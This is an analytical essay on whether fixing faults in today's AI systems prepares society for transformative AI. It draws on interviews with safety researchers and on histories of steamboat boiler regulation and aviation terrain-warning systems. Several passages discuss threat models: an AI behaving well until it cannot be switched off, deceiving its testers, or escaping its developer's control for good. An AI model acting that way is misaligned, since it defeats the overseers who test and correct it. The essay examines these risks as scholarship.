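# Preparing for transformative AI by accumulating safety tools, organisations and rules

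## The argument and what it assumes

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns systems already in use, such as chatbots that give dangerous advice or image classifiers that misread a slightly altered picture. Researchers also worry about systems that do not exist yet, above all transformative AI, which would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. They disagree about how far work on current systems helps prepare for transformative AI.

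A central problem in the field is alignment, which means making an AI system try to do what its developers and users intend. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Training strengthens whatever earns good scores, so a system can end up with habits and aims that nobody chose. An unwanted aim may do limited damage in a chatbot, but it could do irreversible damage in a system that ran laboratories, companies or weapons.

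Engineers have made many dangerous machines safe by building them, seeing what went wrong, fixing it and building them again. The accumulation argument is that the same process prepares society for transformative AI. As people find and fix faults in today's systems, the fixes accumulate, along with organisations that look for faults and rules that require the fixes. By the time transformative AI poses a serious problem, society would be able to handle it.

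Society can be ready for a serious problem in two ways. It may already have a solution when the problem appears, such as a training method that works on the new systems. Or it may have the people, tools and authority to find one. This second kind of readiness works only if the problem develops slowly enough for them to find a solution in time.

### The argument in steps

Supporters have mostly put the accumulation argument in interviews and short essays, a few sentences at a time. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, it runs like this:

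1. AI becomes transformative gradually, so people use and study many weaker systems first.
2. The weaker systems fail, and some of their failures have the same causes as the failures that could make transformative AI dangerous.
3. Developers, researchers and governments notice these failures and correct the causes.
4. Each correction leaves something behind: a technique, a group of people who understand the problem, an organisation, a rule.
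5. What earlier corrections left behind still works, or at least helps, when more powerful systems arrive.
6. So when transformative AI arrives, society has either a working solution to its serious problems or the means to find one before the damage is beyond repair.

Each step looks modest. Together they take five things for granted.

1. *Faults show early.* Nobody can learn from the failures of weaker systems (premise 2) if the dangerous fault first appears in the system that does the great damage. An AI system might, for example, behave well for as long as people could still switch it off, and badly only afterwards.
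2. *Fixes last.* A correction leaves nothing behind (premise 4) if it soon stops working or people abandon it. Users might find a way around a chatbot's safeguards within weeks of every repair, so that its developers do the same job again each year.
3. *Fixes carry over to stronger systems.* Premise 5 depends on this. A training method in which people grade an AI system's answers could work for years and then break down once the answers become too hard for people to judge.
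4. *Fixes arrive in time.* The conclusion has a deadline in it, and researchers might need ten years to solve a problem that developers run into after three.
5. *Early failures are survivable.* Correcting a cause (premise 3) takes somebody who is still there to do it and still has the power to. The first AI system to escape its developer's control might also be strong enough that nobody ever gets the control back.

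Some of these assumptions are in tension. An early AI failure has to be bad enough that people act on it but mild enough that they recover, and nothing guarantees that its severity will fall in that range.

How much each assumption matters also depends on the form of readiness. A finished solution is of little use unless it works on the stronger system. This matters less for a capacity to find solutions, because people who made a fix that later broke have still learned how to look for the next one. But a capacity takes time to use, so the deadline matters more. Both forms require early failures that are survivable, and critics object most strongly to this assumption, arguing that the decisive AI failure may give no warning and allow no second attempt.

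### Who has made the argument

The fullest record of the argument in its supporters' own words comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. In 2019 the group interviewed five people chosen for their relative optimism about advanced AI, so the interviews can explain their optimism but can't show how common it was. According to *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020), all five seemed to expect progress without a sudden jump. Three of them, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Paul Christiano, also said they were hopeful because people would fix problems as they came up.

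Bergal contrasted this with the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned of disaster from advanced AI. As Bergal understood MIRI's researchers, they expect human-level AI to arrive fast and perhaps in a jump. They also expect developers to have an incentive to hide a fault by working around the symptom and returning the system to use. Optimists and pessimists therefore disagree early in the argument, about whether AI will develop gradually and whether people will correct causes or symptoms.

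In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, guessed that there was a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction, even without further effort from longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. The estimate covers only extinction caused by AI systems that work against humans in pursuit of their own goals, not other AI catastrophes. He assumed that past safety research and conscientious AI researchers would remain. Shah called the figure extremely rough. He first answered 80 to 90%, and said that 90% felt far too confident.

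Shah's main reason was that he expected progress to be gradual. AI systems would fail in ways short of extinction before any of them could fail in a way that caused it, and researchers would learn from the smaller failures. He gave the example of fairness, where a great deal of research followed after someone noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair. Companies kept using the systems meanwhile, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example is decent evidence that researchers respond to a visible fault, but much weaker evidence about a fault that people would have to fix before they used the system at all.

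He gave less weight to two further reasons. He expected more powerful systems to rely on concepts that humans also use, which would make the systems easier to understand. He also doubted that an AI system would consist of a fixed goal attached to a general-purpose intelligence, as many arguments for AI risk assume. In addition, he thought developers would be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everybody else.

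Shah's estimate depends heavily on the premise of gradual progress. For a world in which AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at about 70% instead of 10%, though he trusted the higher number even less than the lower one.

AI Impacts also asked Shah about faults that nobody recognises as faults. He answered that if AI did cause extinction, it would almost certainly do so through deception, and that he would be very surprised if no earlier system had attempted deception in a way that people noticed. He conceded that he had no particular argument to rule that out, so at this point the assumption that faults show early rested on his intuition.

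Gleave, another Berkeley doctoral student, put more weight on the size of the future workforce. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), he said that many AI researchers thought it was too early to work on the problem, but that "100s of times more people" would be working on it as transformative AI got closer. They would also have better tools, since techniques that nobody has invented yet may solve problems that look hard now. On this view, readiness is a capacity that would mostly develop late.

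Gleave gave about a 10% chance that AI safety is as hard as MIRI fears, in which case he thought probably nothing would help. He gave a 20–30% chance that people would solve it by default unless they were completely careless, and 60–70% to a middle range where safety work makes a difference. He was optimistic, but he still saw a 60–70% chance that advanced AI would pose a significant risk of harm without additional safety efforts. He was bothered by the culture of the field, which he said had "almost gotten obsessed" with flashy results. He observed that aeronautical engineers care far more about reliability, and even they have accidents with their first designs.

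Christiano, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, listed ways the case for doom could fail. He called them "saving throws", according to Shah's summary in an alignment newsletter. There may be no problem at all, a little effort may be enough to deal with it, or everyone may agree not to build the dangerous systems. Any one of these would be enough to avoid doom, and he estimated that AI risk lowers the expected value of the future by roughly 10%.

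That 10% is not a probability of disaster. Christiano started from the idea that few things can each reduce the future's value by a tenth, since otherwise no value would remain. One reader of the newsletter replied that a person falling from a 90-storey building could reason in the same way. Most of the value lies in the cases where there is a net, but that doesn't make a net likely. The objection seems right. Christiano's starting point is a poor guide to how safe anyone is, though it may still be a good guide to where effort is useful.

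Shah's disagreement with MIRI bears more directly on accumulation. He told the interviewers that many people in machine learning expect to try a lot of things, run into some problems and probably solve them. He thought this was the most important point of disagreement between optimists and pessimists, and he was not comfortable with a plan that relied on so much trial and error. According to Shah, MIRI expects trial and error to produce solutions that only appear to work.

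Christiano said he might change his mind if a stronger AI system behaved well until it saw a chance to betray its users, and then did so without catastrophic results. That would be a precursor, a minor failure with the same cause as a possible disaster. He was not troubled that few people were worried yet. Bergal (2019) reported in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* that Christiano thought the evidence too thin to justify confident pessimism, so people who were calm then might still become worried as human-level AI came closer.

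Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, shared the optimism but disagreed with accumulating safety work in advance. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that most effort should wait until there are concrete designs to work on, because people will know more by then and can still use the resources they save now. He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 founding a field to study nuclear war or addiction to social media. He thought a field was worth building just before it was needed. Until then, he wanted a small core of people, perhaps a dozen, who know enough to keep asking whether the time has come.

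Hanson also thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and Bergal (2019) suspected that this explained much of his disagreement with people who worry about AI risk. However, one can accept his advice without sharing this forecast. By 2026 there were concrete designs, such as Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model that Google released with a report on its safety tests. Someone who accepts Hanson's rule therefore has a reason to work on the faults of such models now, whatever year human-level AI arrives.

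### Shah's restatement in 2026

80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice and runs a podcast, published a new interview with Shah in 2026. By then he led the work on alignment and safety at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. He stressed that the opinions were his own, but readers may want to remember that he was now judging the prospects of an industry that employed him.

He remained optimistic, first because no argument he had seen showed that catastrophic misalignment was the likely outcome rather than a plausible one. His second reason was the accumulation argument, that people will see many of the problems in advance and do something about them. In his method, researchers look at what goes wrong now, forecast what will go wrong with the next few models, perhaps a year ahead, and deal with it through ordinary machine-learning research.

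The new version comes with a large qualification. Shah said that AI systems will at some point go from too weak to take over to strong enough, and that safety techniques have to work both before and after that change. A system that could tell when it had become strong enough could behave well until then. Shah answered that researchers can study the underlying difficulties beforehand, such as overseeing a system that is more capable than its overseers, and iterate on solutions. That is a reasonable answer about capacity, but it does not show that a finished solution would still work once systems were strong enough to take over, and Shah did not claim that it did.

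Rob Wiblin, the host, remarked that many people are hopeful because they find present models helpful and easy to steer. Shah, one of the argument's best-known defenders, gave this little weight. He had first become worried about systems whose arguments people cannot follow and whose reasoning is alien to them, and present systems are basically not like that. He therefore doesn't see the success of alignment methods so far as much evidence that fixes will carry over to future problems.

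Shah argued that if AI systems speed up the research that makes AI more powerful, they should also speed up alignment research, because the two kinds of work are so alike. But governing AI takes different skills, and he doubted that most people in government would want to use AI to go faster. On this account, the safety techniques could be ready in time while the organisations and rules are late. He said he would be shocked if no problem needed government action. He thought little of companies' written commitments and favoured outside auditors with detailed knowledge.

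### Three neighbouring positions

Several writers accept part of the accumulation argument but disagree with an important part of it. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, objects to relying on accidents to learn what is unsafe. In The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, he recalls that the first cars had no seat belts and that early X-ray technicians worked without shielding, and many lost hands to radiation damage. Industries found the causes of such disasters and removed them. Crawford calls this a reliable path to safety whose only problem was that people had to die first.

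During the twentieth century, societies did more safety work in advance, testing drugs before sale and inspecting restaurants before they opened. Crawford wants them to go further in that direction with AI, though he also complains that excessive caution has stunted nuclear power and delayed medical treatments. More foresight would make his argument depend less on early failures being survivable. It would also remove some of the argument's historical support, since in the history he describes, societies mostly learned after things had gone wrong.

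Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, agrees that safety will come from many contributions but denies that it will come by itself. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a January 2025 post on the blog Windows on Theory, he argues that no single "magic" insight will solve the problem. He expects defence in depth, in which several imperfect safeguards catch what others miss. Some of these safeguards have to be in place early. He points out that a brilliant method for finding software flaws would be of little use if nobody had already built a way to send trustworthy fixes to millions of machines.

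Barak is confident that fixes will carry over to future systems, because he expects those systems to be largely scaled-up versions of present ones. For the same reason, he doubts any safety method that shows no sign of working today. He worries more about time, because commercial aviation took 50 years to cut its death rate per distance flown by a factor of about a hundred, and AI does not have that long. Even a known fix can spread slowly. Researchers knew in 1996 of weaknesses in MD5, a formula that computes a short fingerprint of a file so that a computer can detect tampering. Practical attacks followed in 2004, but many systems still used MD5 as late as 2020.

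Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from the other end, with the society that has to absorb the failures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they argue for resilience, which they define, following the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". It means acting before a harm occurs so as to limit the damage when it does. They sort the policies into four groups:

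- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press;
- building capacity, through research funding, transparency and technical expertise in government;
- measures that help whatever AI turns out to be, among them early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers;
- measures such as the open release of models, which help if AI is an ordinary technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

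A society could be resilient in this sense without having fixed any AI system. The resilience position therefore differs from the accumulation argument, though the two support each other, because a resilient society can survive more failures.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that faults show early, because organisations do not trust a new system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in minor ones. They expect a system that took its instructions absurdly literally to fail long before it reached that point. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and note that defenders can inspect the inside of the system and use AI to help.

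One of their own examples doesn't fit this view well. The company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis. The fault was discovered only after the tool had reached patients, even though nobody had designed it to pass the tests.

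The two authors have since moved some way towards those who expect rapid change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation and placed it on a chart with two axes: how seriously one takes AI's power to transform society, and how seriously one takes the obstacles that slow its effects. They want to be high on both. They put many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, high on the first and low on the second. They put people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed low on the first and high on the second.

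They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think how soon its effects arrive will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They see alignment as one of many defences, and resilience as the most neglected. They also say institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. This is more demanding than simply adding organisations and rules, because old ones may have to change before new ones are useful.

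### Where evidence could come from

Bergal noticed that much of the optimists' reasoning was not technical. Economists or sociologists might be better than safety researchers at judging whether people will correct a broken system or hide the fault. Bergal suggested looking at cases where companies had corrected software against their short-term interest. Shah told AI Impacts that historical studies of how people dealt with new technologies could change his mind. History can't show how people would handle a disaster that nobody survives, but it can test the other assumptions.

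Among the cases from older technologies and medicine, steam boilers test whether fixes and rules arrive in time, and commercial aviation tests whether an industry can learn from small failures before large ones happen. Leaded petrol tests whether people act on a fault they already know about, and Covid-19 vaccines test whether research can prepare for a threat nobody has yet identified. Among the AI cases, training on human judgements tests whether a method carries over to stronger systems, and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) test whether fixes last. Evaluators (organisations that check models for danger) and companies' published safety frameworks test whether scrutiny builds up from one model to the next, and AI laws test whether binding rules do.

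## Steam boilers: a century from explosions to a common code

On 9 June 1816 a boiler burst on the steamboat *Washington* near Marietta, Ohio, and the scalding water killed several of the crew. *The Future Of An Explosion*, a history in the magazine *Invention & Technology*, counts this as the first deadly explosion on an American steamboat. American engineers did not have a common code for building boilers until 1914–15. In the century between, people tried research, safety devices, inspections, licences and insurance, so the history of boilers can show how long each kind of fix takes.

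### Why boilers burst

James Watt's steam engines ran at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi), and Watt opposed higher pressures because he expected the boilers to explode. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson describes this history in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, a paper from the early 1990s reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Soon after Watt's patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England designed high-pressure engines. These were light, cheap and strong enough to drive a boat against the currents of the Mississippi and the Ohio. By the mid-1850s some ran at more than 200 psi, according to *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008), a thesis on steamboat safety.

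A western steamboat's boiler was a long horizontal iron cylinder with a fire at one end and wide pipes, called flues, running through it. Hot gas from the fire passed along the flues and heated the water around them. The water also kept the flues cool enough to stay strong. If the water level fell and exposed the flues, the iron could glow red, soften and give way. Bernhardt puts the usual depth of water above the flues at an inch, compared with about 14 inches in a locomotive.

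The water level fell most easily when a boat stopped, because the pumps that fed the boilers ran off the engine and stopped with it, while the crew kept the fire going to have steam ready for departure. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) point out in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* that most explosions therefore happened at or near a dock. Passengers made things worse by crowding to one side at landings, which tilted the boat and drained the higher boilers into the lower ones. Engineers had a margin of an inch, and they checked the level by opening small taps in the boiler. Foam could make the reading wrong by four to six inches, according to an 1840 report by the Senate Committee on Commerce.

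Other boilers burst because the iron was poor, the plates were thin, the rivet holes did not line up or mud collected inside. Engineers also weighed down or tied down the safety valve, which was supposed to release steam when the pressure rose too high. Some of them were racing, but Bernhardt also gives safety as a reason, since a boat without enough power could be swept onto rocks or into another boat. The Senate Committee on Commerce counted 886 deaths from explosions and 591 from snags, shipwrecks, gales and collisions combined, which contradicts Bernhardt's claim that such accidents drowned many more people than explosions killed.

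Engineers disagreed about what made boilers explode. Some thought the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen blew up. Others thought fresh water turned into steam all at once when it met overheated iron or steam, and still others blamed electricity. Many rivermen believed only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler. The answer mattered in practice because an engineer who feared a burst of steam would hesitate to pump water into a boiler that was running dry.

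### The experiments of the 1830s

Philadelphia's city council appointed a committee on boiler explosions in 1817. It recommended two safety valves on every boiler, one of them locked to prevent tampering, and a pressure test like the one gunmakers used on barrels. The state legislature ignored the recommendations. In 1824 the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people, and a bill in the House of Representatives did not become law. In February 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis, killing perhaps 60.

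This time Congress asked the Treasury secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. Ingham read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the practical use of science, was already collecting information about explosions, and he offered it money for experiments. The scientist Alexander Dallas Bache drew up a programme that would cost about $1,500. Invention & Technology calls this the federal government's first payment for private research.

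The researchers built an iron boiler three feet long and a small glass one that let them watch the water. They blew up other boilers in a quarry outside the city. A second group built a machine to measure how much strength iron and copper lost as they got hotter. The experiments ruled out the hydrogen theory and showed that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as violently as a sudden one. When the researchers injected water into overheated steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further the more water they added.

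The Institute published its results in 1836 and 1837 and recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties. Few people on the rivers read them. Langlois and colleagues found that only 500 copies of the report were printed separately from the Institute's journal. In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce still attributed explosions partly to spray turning instantly into steam when it met overheated steam, an idea the experiments had contradicted four years earlier. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents reprinted long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000, and Langlois and colleagues consider that year the turning point in popular understanding. Some of the old theories persisted even after that. A trade magazine was still attacking the electrical theory in March 1872, in an article included in *Boiler Explosions*, an online collection of old heating literature.

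### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

On 25 April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle*, a boat famous for its speed, exploded near Cincinnati. White (2019), in *Blood and Steam*, puts the death toll at 81, the Senate committee put it at 120, and Langlois and colleagues put it at 151. The Senate had already passed a safety bill, and the explosion led the House to act. In July Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, the first federal safety regulation.

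The Act required every steamboat's boilers to be inspected twice a year but did not say what the inspectors should test. The owner paid the inspector five dollars for each inspection. The Senate committee reported that some inspectors signed certificates without going on board and took the captain's word that everything was in good condition. A rule telling captains to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped could even cause explosions, because it let steam out while no pump was putting water in, so the flues were left bare sooner.

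Congress had also tried to deter carelessness. A crew member whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years of hard labour. In a lawsuit, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners could not pay damages.

Explosions continued. Estimates of the deaths they caused nationwide from 1816 to 1848 range from about 2,200 to 3,270. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* attributes more than 700 further deaths to seven explosions in the eight months before the second law, but the data Langlois and colleagues use for the western rivers imply only about 240 deaths in all of 1852.

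Congress passed that law on 30 August 1852. Once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler on a passenger steamboat with cold water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working level. Water hardly expands when a plate gives way, so a weak boiler would leak or split without exploding. The Act capped the working pressure of a standard new boiler at 110 psi. It also required iron stamped with its maker's name and quality, and a water supply that worked whether or not the boat was moving. Inspectors could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach. They also licensed engineers and pilots, and could revoke those licences. Nine supervising inspectors, on government salaries of $1,500 a year, oversaw the local ones.

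Bernhardt found that riverboats usually ran at 175 to 200 psi, above the Act's limit, and that inspectors were satisfied if they could keep the pressure down to 170. The limit therefore probably contributed little to any lives the Act saved.

White argues that fear of sudden, random death produced these laws, and that Americans had not changed their minds about regulation in general. Consistent with this, Congress considered a bill after the *Aetna* explosion, asked for an investigation after the *Helen McGregor* and passed a law after the *Moselle*. The accumulation argument depends on early failures being bad enough to make people act, and for steamboats that meant explosions that each killed dozens of people.

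### Did the rules make boilers safer?

The standard account is the historian John Burke's 1966 article *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*. In Burke's account, the country first trusted steamboat owners to protect passengers out of self-interest, and this failed. Public outcry and pressure from scientifically minded citizens then led to federal rules, which improved with experience and made the boats safe.

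Langlois and two fellow economists questioned the first part of this account, that the unregulated system was failing. Earlier historians had counted explosions and deaths but did not know how much people travelled. The economists had a corrected list of explosions, which Denault had compiled from shipping directories, and estimates of person-miles (one passenger or crew member carried one mile) on the western rivers. The table gives some of their figures. Multiplying the rates by the traffic gives the number of explosions.

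| Year | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 | 4 | 79.5 | 596 |
| 1838 | 594 | 14 | 23.6 | 475 |
| 1852 | 2,036 | 16 | 7.9 | 117 |
| 1853 | 2,295 | 5 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 1860 | 2,777 | 6 | 2.2 | 40 |

Between 1825 and 1852 the rate of explosions fell by 90%, but traffic grew fortyfold, so the number of explosions still rose. Newspapers reported the explosions, and nobody at the time could calculate the rate. The public was right that more boilers were exploding, even though steamboat journeys were getting safer.

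To separate the effect of the laws from this trend, the economists fitted an equation of this form:

ln(explosions per million person-miles) = a + b × year + c × ln(age of fleet) + d × ln(crowding) + k × law

Here "law" is 0 up to 1852 and 1 from 1853. The estimate of k was −1.05, which means about 65% fewer explosions per person-mile than the other factors would predict. The same calculation for deaths gives a reduction of about 83%. A similar term for the 1838 Act was never statistically significant. As a check, the economists tested the later law as if it had begun in other years. They found no significant effect for 1848 or 1850, and weaker effects for 1854 and 1856.

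They also projected the trend from before the law into the years after it. The projected rate for 1853 was 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles, more than four times the actual rate. For 1860 it was 3.7, less than twice the actual rate. At that pace of decline, the projected rate would have reached the actual 1853 level in about 1864. By this estimate, the Act brought explosions down to that level about ten years sooner than the existing trend would have.

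Even that may overstate the law's effect. In the few years before 1852, many boats had adopted stronger boiler ends, glass water gauges and the "doctor pump", which could feed the boilers while the boat was standing still. The statistics cannot cleanly separate the effects of these improvements from those of the law, which came at almost the same time, particularly with only eight years of data after it. Denault's dissertation, completed a year before the joint paper, was more sceptical. As Bernhardt summarises it, nobody can show that the inspection service reduced the rate of deaths and injuries.

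Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government's research may have done more for safety than its rules. This is their least supported conclusion, because their equation doesn't measure research. The main evidence is that understanding spread after 1849, shortly before the sharpest fall in explosions, but the doctor pump spread then too. Their case against Burke is much stronger. Boatbuilders and mechanics had been making boilers safer for decades before any effective rule required it, through many small improvements in how they built and ran them.

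### The Evans safety guard

One product of the Institute's research shows how a fix can fail even with scientific and government support. French law required boilers to have plugs made of an alloy that melted when the boiler got too hot. The Institute discovered that steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy, which made it unreliable, so Bache proposed enclosing the alloy in a tube. Cadwallader Evans, a son of the engine designer Oliver Evans, worked on the idea from 1832 and had finished a device, the Evans safety guard, by 1850. When the alloy melted, the guard warned the engineer that the boiler was in danger.

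The guard had passionate supporters, including Captain Thomas Haldeman, who wanted a law to make every steamboat carry it. In December 1850 he watched the *Knoxville* blow up at New Orleans. Haldeman wrote that a boy had offered the boat's engineer a pamphlet by Evans on explosions that same day. The engineer declined it, saying that he "understood his business, and had no use for such books".

The 1852 Act came close to that. It required a fusible alloy on the flues without naming any device, and the Treasury adopted the Evans guard. By 1855 hundreds of boats carried one. Engineers called it "humbug" and an "intolerable nuisance". Bernhardt, who read more than 800 pages of Treasury records, describes a long quarrel over who should control the engine. Officials saw the guard as insurance against drunk or ignorant engineers, while the engineers thought it took away their judgement and their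 power when they needed both. The chemist James Booth spent years trying to produce an accurate alloy for it. In 1859 the engineers rebelled, and by the early 1860s the inspectors, many of whom came from the same trade, had quietly abandoned the guard.

These engineers also often disabled safety valves, so their dislike of the guard is weak evidence that it was bad. But they were the people best placed to notice whether it worked, and Bernhardt concludes that it apparently did not work well. The assumption that fixes last depends on the people who have to work with a fix as well as on its design. The pressure test had an advantage here because it took place once a year and did not interfere with anyone's work on the river.

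### Insurers and the boiler code

Steamboat disasters continued after the rules of 1852. In 1865 the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi with about 2,300 people on board, and the explosion and its aftermath killed more than 1,500 of them. Inspectors had certified the boat for 376 passengers. In 1871 Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life* on steam vessels.

Boilers in factories and locomotives had no federal inspectors. A contributor to Scientific American argued that few steamboats had exploded since the 1852 law and that other boilers needed a similar law. In 1869 Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* still called for compulsory inspection. Some towns along the rivers and lakes copied the federal steamboat rules into their own ordinances, according to a text in the Great Lakes Art Database.

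Insurers filled part of the gap. In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce had complained that insurance protected owners from loss without making passengers any safer. Insurance can make boilers safer if the insurer inspects them and refuses to cover the bad ones, which it has reason to do because it pays for explosions. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, combined insurance with inspection. But no owner had to buy a policy, so the owners with the worst boilers could avoid inspection.

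Leveson reports that by 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people a year in the United States and 14 in Britain. The United States had about twice as many people, which explains only a small part of the difference. She attributes the low British figure to strict standards that Britain had enforced since the late nineteenth century. American states acted one at a time. Massachusetts passed an inspection law for most steam boilers in 1907, which the state's chief justice applied in *Commonwealth v. Breakwater Co* (Rugg, 1913). The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) then wrote the common code of 1914–15, which gave makers and inspectors in different places one set of rules to adopt.

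### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson wanted the software engineers of the early 1990s to learn from boilers before they put computers in charge of dangerous machines. She argued that boilers had lagged behind engines much as software lagged behind computer hardware. Engineers had added safety devices without understanding why boilers exploded, and their designs assumed careful, well-trained crews, which boilers often did not have. When something went wrong, people blamed the operator. Her modern example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose designers had replaced the usual hardware safety locks with software. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, before the company added hardware safety devices.

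She concluded that engineers should keep dangerous systems simple, add complexity only as they learn, and test their safety methods by experiment. She thought trial and error works but is a very slow way to gather knowledge. The boiler dates support her view that it is slow, and the Evans guard supports her point that a technical device can fail for social reasons.

Leveson's history is less reliable. Relying on Burke, she wrote that explosions kept increasing until the 1852 law corrected the problem. That is true of the number of explosions but not of the risk. She also wanted scientific understanding to come first, but rivermen knew that low water and explosions went together long before they knew why, and the doctor pump worked for them without a correct theory.

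Some AI researchers have since used the steam engine as a measure of how hard alignment is, but boilers are an easier case in at least two ways. A fault in an AI model is present in every copy, whereas a weak boiler plate endangers only one boat. A deceptive AI system might also behave well only while it is being tested, which a boiler cannot do at its annual test.

### How long each fix took

| Fix | Date | Years after the first deadly explosion |
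|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia committee recommends pressure tests and a locked valve | 1817 | 1 |
| Franklin Institute reports on causes and materials | 1836–37 | 20–21 |
| First federal law, with little effect | 1838 | 22 |
| Research findings reach a wide readership | 1849 | 33 |
| Federal law with tests, licences and paid inspectors | 1852 | 36 |
| Inspectors abandon the Evans guard | early 1860s | about 45 |
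| Hartford insures and inspects boilers | 1866 | 50 |
| ASME boiler code | 1914–15 | 98–99 |

Ignorance explains only part of the delay, since Philadelphia's committee had asked for a pressure test and a locked valve in 1817, 35 years before Congress wrote both into law. Thousands of people died in the meantime. But even the worst explosion did little harm beyond the boat and the people on or near it, so lawmakers always had another chance to get the rules right.

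## Commercial aviation: learning from accidents and near misses

Steamboat owners learned mostly from boiler explosions. Airlines, aircraft makers and regulators learn from crashes too, but they also collect reports of near misses and check new designs before passengers fly. Aviation is probably the best example in support of the accumulation argument, because the risk of dying on a flight has fallen for half a century. But in two recent aviation disasters, people had a warning and did not act on it in time.

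### Flying into mountains

In a controlled flight into terrain, a qualified crew flies a properly working aircraft into the ground, a mountain or the sea without realising the danger. In the late 1990s such crashes still killed more people in commercial aviation than any other kind of accident, according to *SE001* (Potter, 2006), a report by an official at the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

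On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 727 was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, outside Washington. The controller cleared the crew for the approach while they were 44 nautical miles away. The crew thought this allowed them to descend to 1,800 feet at once, but that height was safe only closer to the airport. The aircraft hit Mount Weather in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died.

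The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents, found that the pilots and controllers had misunderstood each other's responsibilities. It also criticised the FAA, which had known for several years that controllers' terminology confused pilots, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's history of the crash, *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’*.

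Six weeks before the crash, a United Airlines crew had almost hit the ground at the same place on the same approach. They reported it to United's new anonymous reporting programme, and United warned its own pilots and told the FAA. But the industry had no reliable way to spread such warnings quickly, as NASA explained in *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996).

After the crash, the FAA changed its procedures so that controllers would state altitude limits when clearing an aircraft for this kind of approach. It also set up a national system for reporting hazards and required airlines to install a ground proximity warning system. The engineer Don Bateman developed this device, which measured the height above the ground directly below and sounded an alarm if the ground was getting closer too fast. It could not detect terrain ahead, so a crew flying towards a steep slope had little time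 to react.

In 1992 the Flight Safety Foundation brought together more than 150 representatives of airlines, manufacturers and others with the goal of halving these crashes within five years. *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (Young, 2025) describes the checklists and training that resulted, including practice in climbing away from the ground after an alarm. The foundation also published a study of 156 crashes from 1988 to 1994, in which 75% of the aircraft had no warning system. Such systems had existed for almost 20 years by then, but much of the world had not adopted them.

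In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. Bateman's team at Honeywell was developing a better system, which compared the aircraft's position with a stored map and could warn of a mountain ahead. The NTSB recommended that the FAA examine the system and require it if it worked. Two government studies estimated that it could have prevented 95 to 100% of the crashes they analysed. In March 2000 the FAA issued a rule requiring operators to install it by March 2005, 30 years after the TWA crash.

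Potter reported that, as of May 2006, no American-registered aeroplane with the new system had flown into terrain. But the system still depended on the crew to act on its warnings. In 2010 an Airblue crew flew an Airbus into hills near Islamabad while the warnings were sounding.

On scheduled airlines, these crashes fell from 1.5 per million departures in the 1960s to 0.15 by 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Don Bateman*. Learmount's *North America and western Europe's accidents fall* reported a hundredfold drop in risk since 1975 for large jets registered in North America and western Europe. These improvements can't all be attributed to the warning systems, because cockpit screens and navigation computers spread over the same period. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, all of these technologies together made the fatal crash rate 87% lower in the third generation of jets than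 in the second. The warning systems also carried over easily to new aircraft, because new models can use the same terrain maps.

### Why investigation, reporting and certification need each other

The NTSB does not write safety rules, so it can criticise the FAA without criticising its own work. But it can only recommend changes, and the FAA may delay or refuse them.

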